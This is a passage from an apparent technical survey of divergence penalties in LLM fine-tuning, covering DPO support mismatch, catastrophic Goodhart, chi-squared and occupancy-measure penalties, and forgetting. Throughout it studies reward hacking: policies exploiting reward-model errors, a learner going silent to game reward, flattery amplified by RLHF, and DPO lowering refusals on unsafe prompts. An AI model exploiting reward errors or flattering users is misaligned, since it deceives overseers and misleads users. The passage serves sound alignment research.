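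The Spider result suggests that the choice of divergence matters, but the strength of its push may be a confounder. When the model's probability for a stored answer is close to zero, forward KL still pushes it back up at full strength, while the push from α = 0.2 fades as the probability falls. Strength clearly matters on Spider, because the Jensen-Shannon version scored 80.8 over 16 attempts with a weight of 0.01 and 84.1 with a weight of 0.2.

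Changing the rehearsal data had equally large effects. One variant, still using Jensen-Shannon, kept only prompts with eight correct answers out of eight and stored all eight answers. This shrank the set from 2,248 prompts to 692 but raised the 16-attempt score on Spider from 84.1 to 87.2. Using every training prompt for both rehearsal and reinforcement learning raised the score to 90.3. That version also scored 76.6 on Bird with 16 attempts, above the untuned model, but its single-attempt score there fell to 57.4, below plain GRPO.

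Theoretical work also suggests that forward KL protects only what appears in its training samples. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) model a learner's old and new tasks as two bell curves of the same shape. They prove that training with forward KL on data from the new task alone drives the weight on the old task to zero, while reverse KL to a target containing both tasks keeps both. In DPH-RL, forward KL preserves old abilities because its training data comes from the original model's answers.

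## Support mismatch: probability on responses the data never covered

Reverse KL heavily penalises a learner for doing what the target almost never does. Although DPO's derivation starts from a reverse KL penalty, DPO is less reliable at keeping a model close to what its reference model might write than online RLHF, which samples from the learner during training. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. Nobody has compared or scored the responses outside the reference model's usual range, and some of them are nonsense or harmful.

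### What the pairs leave undetermined

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the data compare only the first two. People prefer the first in 80% of comparisons, and β is 1. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two compared responses, so any policy that makes the first response four times as likely as the second has the lowest possible loss. Here are two such policies:

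| Policy | DPO loss | Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref) | Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.792, 0.198, 0.01) | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| B: (0.08, 0.02, 0.90) | 0.50 | 3.84 | 2.45 |

B makes the third response 90 times as likely as the reference model does, although the data contain no information about it. SFT on the first response would favour A, whose loss is 0.23, compared with 2.53 for B.

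Training might not reach a policy like B. If each response had its own logit, gradient steps would raise the first logit, lower the second by the same amount and leave the third unchanged. Training would end at about (0.794, 0.198, 0.008), close to A. But if the rejected response starts out very likely, as with a reference of (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the same kind of steps raise the third response from 1% to 4.8% by the time the first two are about equally likely. In a real network, responses also share weights, so a step on one pair can change the probability of any other response.

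In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it never appeared in the preference pairs. The learned reward model also overrated some responses missing from the pairs, but PPO kept them unlikely because its KL penalty applied to them directly.

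### The claim that DPO cannot leave the reference's support

Some papers say the opposite. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO can never learn a preferred response to which the reference model gives almost no probability. In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call learning such a response mathematically impossible. Both groups reason that KL(π‖π_ref) becomes infinite if the learner gives a response some probability and the reference gives it none, so a policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty must avoid that response.

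This is correct for the exact optimum when the reference probability is zero. It doesn't carry over to a policy such as B, which minimises DPO's loss on a finite set of pairs, because that loss doesn't measure the penalty on other responses. Standard language models also never give a response exactly zero probability, and a high enough reward can make even a one-in-a-billion response dominate the optimal policy (see the section on reward-weighted targets).

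Both papers also argue that the gradient vanishes. A pair's weight in DPO does shrink as the gap g grows, in proportion to σ(−g). Zhang and colleagues infer a near-zero weight from the tiny denominator in π/π_ref, but at the start of training the numerator is equally tiny, so the ratio is 1 and the pair gets its usual weight.

The later fading is a problem, as Yang and colleagues describe. At β = 0.1, σ(−g) falls from 0.5 to 0.01 once the preferred response has gained 46 nats of log probability relative to the rejected one. A long response that started at a probability of e^−200 could gain that much and still be far too unlikely to appear in a sample. So DPO can learn very unlikely responses, but it has trouble doing so. Yang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on the corrected answers first and run DPO afterwards. In a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 4,800 examples, this worked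 much better than DPO alone.

### How much coverage each method needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, ask how well the data must represent a policy before a method can guarantee good results. They use two conditions:

- Global coverage requires a finite limit C_glo on the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for every prompt, every response and every possible policy. In the three-response case, C_glo is about 100, because a policy could always give the third response.
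- KL-ball coverage limits the same ratio only for policies whose reverse KL from the reference is at most some radius. With a radius of 0.19 nats, the third response's probability can't exceed about 0.12, so the limit is about 12.

Both bounds assume that the pairs come from the reference model and that each method has learned the true reward with an average squared error of ε on that model's responses. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit one, β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. DPO's value of reward minus KL penalty then falls short of the best achievable value by at most an amount proportional to C_glo·√ε. The bound for online RLHF replaces C_glo with the limit for a KL ball of radius 2R′/β, where R′ is a bound on the absolute value of the learned reward.

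That radius follows because the reference model has zero penalty and moving away from it can raise the reward by at most 2R′, so the best policy's penalty never exceeds 2R′. In the three-response case, with R′ and β both 1, suppose the reward model gets the gap between the first two responses right but overrates the third as much as the bound allows. The RLHF optimum still gives the third response a probability of only 2.9%. To produce B, a reward model would have to score the third response 6.3 above the first. The bound limits that gap to 2, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no such limit.

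A small β removes much of this protection. At β = 0.1, the radius is 20 nats, but no policy in the example can be more than 4.6 nats from the reference.

Song and colleagues also prove that DPO needs global coverage. If a policy gives every covered response an implicit reward √ε lower than the optimal policy does, the average squared error is exactly ε, but the probability of each covered response shrinks by a factor of exp(−√ε/β), and the lost probability goes to uncovered responses. With √ε and β both 0.1, the covered responses lose 63% of their probability. If the reference gives the uncovered responses zero probability, the reverse KL is infinite.

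The proof requires that exact zero, which real models never assign, so a real DPO model's reverse KL can be very large but not infinite. Real models therefore also satisfy global coverage, but with a constant C_glo too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, some 100-token response must have a reference probability of 10^−500 or less, so C_glo is at least 10^500.

DPO doesn't guarantee a small forward KL either. Suppose the implicit reward is 100 too high for a response with a reference probability of 10^−8. This adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error. But at β = 0.1, with true rewards between 0 and 1, the policy gives that response almost all the probability. The policy's forward KL relative to the reference then exceeds 900 nats, although its reverse KL is at most 18.4 nats.

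### Restoring the penalty on the learner's own samples

If DPO's weakness is that it applies the penalty only to recorded pairs, applying one to the learner's own responses as well should help. Song and colleagues do this without a reward model in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which combines the DPO loss with a reverse KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples from the learner. They compared HyPO with DPO on summarising posts, using Pythia models, three seeds per method and GPT-4 as the judge.

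| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO and had a higher win rate. It also drifted less in longer runs of five passes over the data. Its win rate was still below PPO's, so the missing penalty explains only part of DPO's disadvantage.

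The chat results are less clear. HyPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. But the HyPO run also penalized long responses, which may account for some of the gain. The run took 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO.

Other methods add a forward KL penalty to DPO, using samples from the reference model. This would also separate A from B. But forward KL hardly depends on how unlikely the new responses are. If half the probability moves to a one-in-a-billion response, forward KL is 0.69 nats and reverse KL is 9.7. The next section covers a third option, chi-squared preference optimisation, which changes the penalty inside the DPO loss.

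### DPO and PPO on safety and code

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on the SafeRLHF dataset, whose responses came from models other than the one being trained. They trained Llama-2-7B to put safety ahead of helpfulness and used learned evaluators to score both, with helpfulness scored relative to an existing model.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
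| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after more SFT, on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Bringing the reference model closer to the data raised safety by 16 points, as one would expect if mismatch was part of the problem. Removing pairs in which both responses had the same safety label raised it by another 24 points, so the choice of pairs mattered at least as much. Iterative DPO, in which the model generates new responses and a reward model labels them, matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness.

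The gap was wider on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless code. DPO trained on pairs of programs supplied with the dataset, not on the model's own. But iterative DPO solved only 3.2%, so mismatched data can't fully explain the failure. PPO also needed careful tuning. Basic PPO solved 7.7% of problems within 1,000 attempts, compared with 12.0% for SFT.

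### Where the lost probability goes

Sampling the preference pairs from the reference model doesn't reliably keep probability from moving to responses outside the data. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, study likelihood displacement, in which the average log probability of the preferred responses falls even as DPO's loss decreases. They call displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

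Preference training can shift probability to responses outside the data even when each run uses a single prompt and one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never" as its reply to a statement, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over runs with different prompts. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40. By step 25, nearly all the gain had gone to "no" with a leading space, so the reversal of meaning was brief in this model.

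The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It multiplies a vector for the context by a vector for each token, and DPO moves the context vector along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. When the tokens are similar, their shared meaning cancels out. Suppose "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1, −1) and "Yes" is (1, 0.5), where the first number stands for agreement and the second for mildness. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 1). A step in that direction raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5 and leaves the score of "No" unchanged. (Training also changes the token vectors, so this is only part of what happens.)

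The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, and treated refusals as preferable. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Harmful answers were missing from those pairs, like the third response in the earlier example, so the pairs provided no evidence against them.

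Training only on the 5% of pairs whose two responses differed most in the model's internal representations prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusals less. The SFT term helps because it rewards a high probability for the preferred response, not just a wide gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses.

### When leaving the data helps

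The probability of preferred responses can fall without harming the model. If the pairs contain only mediocre responses, a better model has to move probability to responses outside the pairs. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that this displacement is often benign in that setting.

Song and colleagues simulated useful displacement with 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features that determined its reward. The preference pairs covered only 50 responses and left out the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the average log probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response. They could do this because the 50 covered responses varied in all 16 features, which was enough to infer the rewards of the other 50.

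In a second simulation, the responses shared no features. DPO again moved probability to uncovered responses, but the data held no information about which of them were good. This increase is a little surprising, because plain gradient steps on independent logits would lower the total probability of uncovered responses if the policy started uniform. The optimiser or the policy's setup may have contributed.

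Whether it is useful for probability to leak to responses outside the data therefore depends on which responses the network treats as similar. A model that has learned to favor clear explanations may correctly raise the probability of a clearer one that nobody has rated. The refusal experiment went wrong because the pairs differed in ways that had little to do with safety.

### Coverage that improves during training

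A fixed dataset covers the target policy only as well as the model that produced it does. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that coverage can improve if the learner generates the data. In on-policy DPO, the current policy generates a new batch of response pairs each round, an annotator labels them, and DPO fits a new policy. A policy closer to the target generates more informative pairs, which bring the next policy even closer.

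In their analysis, the error bound after a round is proportional to √(C(r)/n). Here r is the policy's distance from the target before the round, n is the batch size, and C(r) measures how poorly a policy at that distance covers the target. A pessimistic choice for C(r) is e^(2r). If the batch size makes the new bound 0.02·eʳ, a policy that starts at distance 5 improves as follows:

| Round | On-policy bound on the distance |
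|---|---|
| Start | 5 |
| 1 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.02 |

Under the same formula, spending all four batches on samples from the starting policy lowers the bound only to 1.48. But if the batches were a quarter of the size, the first round's bound would be 5.9, which is larger than the starting distance, and the improvement would never begin. On-policy training therefore still needs a starting model that covers the target well enough for the first batch to be informative.

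Ignoring constants, getting within a small distance d of the target policy takes about C/d² samples offline, where C is the starting policy's coverage constant. On-policy training takes about C log(1/d) + 1/d² samples, and the 1/d² term doesn't depend on coverage. The theory assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, accurate labels, and a policy class that is linear in known features and contains the target. In experiments, on-policy DPO also beat offline DPO and improved steadily each round.

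Kim and colleagues keep the original reference model in every round. Xu and colleagues tested a form of iterative DPO that uses each round's model as the next round's reference, which changes the target. If every round reaches its optimum for the same reward, K rounds have the same effect as dividing β by K. Some of the safety gain from iterative DPO may therefore have come from stronger optimisation rather than better coverage.

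Offline DPO resembles behaviour cloning in its mismatch between training and use. Behaviour cloning measures errors in states the expert visited, and offline DPO measures them on recorded responses. In use, however, the cloned policy reaches states through its own actions, and the language model generates its own responses. On-policy DPO collects new labels on the model's own responses, much as DAgger collects them in states the learner visits.

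But offline DPO's loss doesn't limit how much probability the policy can put on behaviour outside the data, even when the policy class contains the target. Cloning's log loss does, which is why Foster and colleagues could bound cloning's total error when the learner can represent the expert.

The new theory also treats a whole response as one action, so it leaves out compounding error. Length still affects coverage, because if each of 100 tokens is 10% more likely under the learner than under the reference, the whole response is about 13,800 times as likely. DAgger's expert supplies the right action even when the learner would never have chosen it, whereas a preference label only ranks two responses that the learner wrote.

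## What a divergence penalty guarantees when the reward is wrong

Online RLHF's KL penalty applies to responses that DPO's recorded pairs leave out, and developers also rely on it to limit the effect of the reward model's mistakes. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual argument that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. This argument rests on two assumptions, either of which can fail: that a policy with a small KL from the reference can't gain much from the reward model's errors, and that the reference model itself behaves acceptably.

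### A one-in-a-million outcome

Suppose the reference model writes some response of average quality once in a million tries, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000. A new policy writes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The change has these effects:

- The reverse KL from the reference is 0.01·log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·log(0.99), or about 0.08 nats.
- The chi-squared divergence, Σ(π − π_ref)²/π_ref, is about 0.01²/0.000001, or 100.
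- The expected proxy reward, meaning the score that training maximises, rises by 0.01 × 10,000, or 100. The true reward doesn't change.

The new policy writes the response 10,000 times as often as the reference does. KL depends on the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 9.2, whereas chi-squared depends on the ratio itself. The best policies under the two penalties therefore differ enormously:

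| β | Overrated response, KL penalty | Overrated response, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 0.5% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 0.0006% |

Chi-squared limits the damage because a policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation under the reference. Here √χ² and the error's standard deviation are both 10, so the limit is 100, exactly what the policy gained. KL has no comparable limit based on the standard deviation.

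An error of 10,000 is extreme. If errors can't exceed 1, the same change raises the proxy reward by 0.01, and a KL penalty with β above about 0.12 outweighs that gain. But at β = 0.05, the best policy would still write the overrated response more than 99% of the time.

### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked which kinds of reward error make a KL penalty fail. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero.

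The proof chooses a threshold t and raises the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score. If F(t) is the reference's probability of a score above t, the KL is roughly (c/t)·log(c/(t·F(t))). The table shows the KL needed to add at least 10 when F(t) is t⁻³, a heavy tail, and when it is e⁻ᵗ, a light one:

| Threshold t | Probability above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
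|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the score has a heavy tail, a policy can get the same increase in average score with less divergence from the reference by favoring more extreme responses. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can hardly improve it, so nearly all the gain in score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

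The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely raise both the reward and the KL, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed value, because the policy could then use all of that divergence to exploit errors in the reward.

The result for light tails is more encouraging. If the error and the true reward are independent, the factor exp(reward/β) in the target policy splits into one factor for each. The target then favours high true reward just as strongly as if there were no error. For example, if both follow a standard bell curve and β is 0.5, the best policy raises each by 2, at a cost of 4 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as β shrinks, provided it has no upper bound. (For this to work at every β, the tails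 must fall faster than any exponential, as a bell curve's do.)

Independence between the error and the true reward is a strong assumption. In one counterexample, errors occur only when the true reward is between −1 and 1. Almost all responses with extremely high proxy scores then have true rewards in that range, so selecting for them can't push the average true reward above 1.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one that Starling scored about 1.9 above Llama's average. Llama was so unlikely to write this sequence that a policy producing it 1% of the time would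 diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but 16,000 samples have only a 1.6% chance of including a one-in-a-million response. The search covers rarer responses, though not exhaustively. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of true reward. They cite work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which true reward fell under heavy optimisation, and think dependence between error and true reward may explain the fall. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works.

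### A chi-squared version of DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared penalty to DPO by changing one function. DPO scores a response by β·log u, where u is π/π_ref. Their method, χPO, uses β·(u + log u) and limits the difference between the two scores in a pair. The u term comes from chi-squared and the logarithm from KL. χPO keeps the KL term because this kind of derivation, like that of f-DPO, doesn't work with chi-squared alone.

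The extra term limits how far the target policy can move from the reference more tightly than KL alone. With rewards between 0 and R, no response can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference. Under KL alone, the limit is exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every available policy well. Coverage is measured by the average of π/π_ref over a policy's own responses, which equals 1 + χ² in the definition used above. (Huang and colleagues halve chi-squared, so their chi-squared for the one-in-a-million case would be 50.) The number of comparisons needed is proportional to this average, but the bound also contains e^(2R), and the best β depends on quantities a developer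 doesn't know. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding an SFT term to DPO doesn't give the same guarantee for general policy classes.

One of their examples shows both the benefit and the cost. The reference writes a decent response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses have a probability of 0.0005 each, and one is excellent (reward 1) while the other is worthless. Everything else is worthless too. There is a 14% chance that 1,000 comparisons include neither rare response, and the learned reward may then favour the wrong one. At β = 0.05, the policies compare as follows:

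| Policy | Probability of the favoured rare response | True reward if it is worthless | True reward if it is excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.05% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DPO | 96% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| χPO | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

χPO is safe because it hardly uses the rare response, even when that response is the best one. Raising β to 0.15 also rescues DPO here, with a true reward of 0.47 if the response is worthless. Huang and colleagues' claim is that, as data grow, DPO approaches the decent response's reward much more slowly than χPO, even with the best β for each.

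They also compared the methods on summarising posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using three seeds and GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best scores are almost the same, so χPO's advantage is that it tolerates long training and a small β. But at the same β, χPO has a stronger penalty than the other method, because it adds a chi-squared term to the KL. Comparing the two methods at equal distance from the reference would be a fairer test of the divergence itself.

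### Penalising where a policy goes

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different description of a wrong reward. They assume that proxy and true rewards have a correlation r above zero on the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the reference policy's. With each gain measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

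true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) ]

Here χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures. The proof uses the same limit on averages as the one-in-a-million case. After rescaling, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain has variance 1 − r², so no policy can gain more than √((1 − r²)·χ²) from it. Therefore, if the bracket stays above zero, the true reward has improved.

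This guarantee depends on knowing r. In the one-in-a-million case, if the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy is otherwise perfect, r is only about 0.1. The bound then correctly guarantees no gain and no loss. But a developer who measured r on 16,000 samples would probably miss the overrated response and find a perfect correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula makes the penalty's strength proportional to √(1 − r²), which would then be zero.

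They compare occupancy measures because small changes in action can lead to very different states. If a policy's chance of leaving a safe state rises from 1% to 2% per step, the KL between its old and new actions is only 0.004 nats. Yet its chance of having left within 100 steps rises from 63% to 87%. They prove that no f-divergence penalty on actions, averaged over steps, can guarantee an improvement in true reward across all tasks. (A penalty summed over steps grows with the length of the run, so this particular argument has less force against it.)

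Their method, ORPO, uses a discriminator to estimate the ratio of the occupancy measures, as GAIL does, but compares the learner with a reference policy instead of an expert. The table gives each method's median true reward over five seeds at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
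|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

On glucose control, moving the penalty from actions to occupancy measures gained about 25 points, while switching from KL to chi-squared gained about 1. Computing the divergence over occupancy measures rather than actions mattered more than the choice of divergence, as in imitation learning. The gridworld is an exception, since switching to chi-squared added more than 2 points there when the penalty was on occupancy measures.

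The RLHF test has no occupancy columns because occupancy and action-distribution penalties coincide when a whole response counts as a single action. For KL, they also coincide when each token counts as an action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. In the RLHF test, chi-squared outperformed KL by 0.13, which is small compared with the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The "true" reward in that test was a larger reward model, which policies could also exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues also picked the best penalty strength using the true reward, which developers don't normally have.

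### What chi-squared costs

A chi-squared penalty also discourages good responses that are rare. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries. A policy that solves it half the time has a KL divergence of 2.8 nats from the reference but a chi-squared divergence of about 249. If a correct answer has a reward of 1, a KL penalty allows this improvement at β = 0.14, but a chi-squared penalty allows it only at β = 0.001.

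Chi-squared also compounds over long responses, while KL adds up. A harmless change of style with a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 per token has a total chi-squared of about 21,000 over 1,000 independent tokens, but a total KL of only about 5 nats.

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem also guarantees less improvement than a policy could achieve. At a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward could rise by up to one standard deviation, but the theorem guarantees at most 0.27 standard deviations for r = 0.5 and 0.63 for r = 0.9. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists but the theorem can't guarantee any improvement.

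### When the reference model is unsure

So far, we have assumed that the reference model behaves acceptably. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where it only imitates a trusted agent. Imitation usually makes KL(trusted‖reference) small, and the penalty makes KL(learner‖reference) small, but even together these don't limit KL(learner‖trusted). If the trusted agent never takes an action and the reference takes it once in 1,000 tries, a learner identical to the reference has zero penalty, yet its KL from the trusted agent is infinite. Forward KL training can leave such extra actions in the reference, and the penalty then allows the learner to take them too.

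Their main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the trusted agent's actions and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the agent well, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event E, then maximises reward. If E has never happened, both programs fit the data equally well. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight. A learner can therefore follow the reward-maximising policy after E for a one-off divergence penalty of roughly log(2²⁰), or 14 nats, no matter how long it continues.

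More data from the trusted agent helps very little. It makes some events familiar, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows extremely slowly.

The conclusion that this is dangerous depends on further assumptions. Near-maximal reward must require bad behaviour, the learner must be able to find that behaviour, and its total KL allowance must be large enough to permit it. The learner must also encounter a new event that a short program can describe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no real model is such an imitator, but they expect increasingly careful predictors to share its tendency not to rule things out.

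One experiment tested part of the argument using Mixtral-8x7B as both the reference model and a simulated student. The learner played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Each conversation had 256 tokens and a fixed KL budget. With 20 nats, the learner used much of its budget early to switch to saying nothing, after which the student also said nothing. Each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With 10 nats, the learner made this switch less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the untuned model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat learner and 85% with the 10-nat one.

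Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had at least as large a share of empty replies as shorter ones, although their KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch total KL. The experiment supports their claim that a small, one-time KL penalty can be enough to produce a lasting change in behaviour, but it doesn't test unprecedented events. Their view that human teachers would be silent far less often than the reference model is a plausible guess about the training data.

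As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, based on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted agent, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a KL penalty towards this imitator is at least as strict as one towards the trusted agent. Requests for help become rare over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator at scale.

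Another possible response is to penalize chi-squared divergence instead of KL. If the hidden policy has a millionth of the imitator's weight and the other programs would never act that way, adopting it produces a chi-squared divergence of about a million, compared with a KL divergence of about 14 nats. The larger penalty would deter most learners, but it would also deter useful behaviour that is equally unlikely under the imitator.

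### Errors in ordinary responses

A reward model can also be wrong about responses the reference often writes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if an unwanted trait is overrepresented among the reference's high-reward responses, stronger optimisation makes it more common. Suppose half of the reference's answers flatter the user and the reward model overrates them by 1. With a KL penalty at β = 0.5, optimisation raises the share of flattering answers to 88%. The new policy is only 0.33 nats from the reference in KL and 0.58 in chi-squared, so the change is not large by either measure.

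A divergence penalty limits how far a policy can go in optimizing a wrong reward, but the policy still optimizes it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge and favours correcting the reward itself.

How training reaches a target also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a weaker KL penalty with periodically resetting the reference to the current policy. As with iterative DPO, the two should have the same optimum in theory, and the proxy rewards in the experiments matched that prediction. But resets gave a significantly higher true reward, which the shared optimum can't explain.

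## Behaviour on prompts and tasks outside the tuning data

A divergence penalty applies only to prompts in the tuning data. Developers also want a model to keep its old abilities on other prompts and to use what it has learned in new situations. Researchers call the loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. In 2025, several groups found that reinforcement learning (RL) causes less of it than SFT, although the usual account of mode seeking predicts more, because RL minimises a reverse KL.

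### Reinforcement learning forgets less

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either precise instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge questions (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety datasets. SFT used correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. RL used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

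The table shows the larger models' gains on the training task and average losses elsewhere, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement. REINFORCE is a simpler RL algorithm that weights each response by its raw reward.

| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
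| Llama 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 8.6 | −0.1 |
| Llama 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 6.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 | 11.9 | −0.1 |

SFT improved instruction following more than GRPO did but caused far more forgetting on every task. Lowering SFT's learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models then learned less of the new task, even with more passes over the data.

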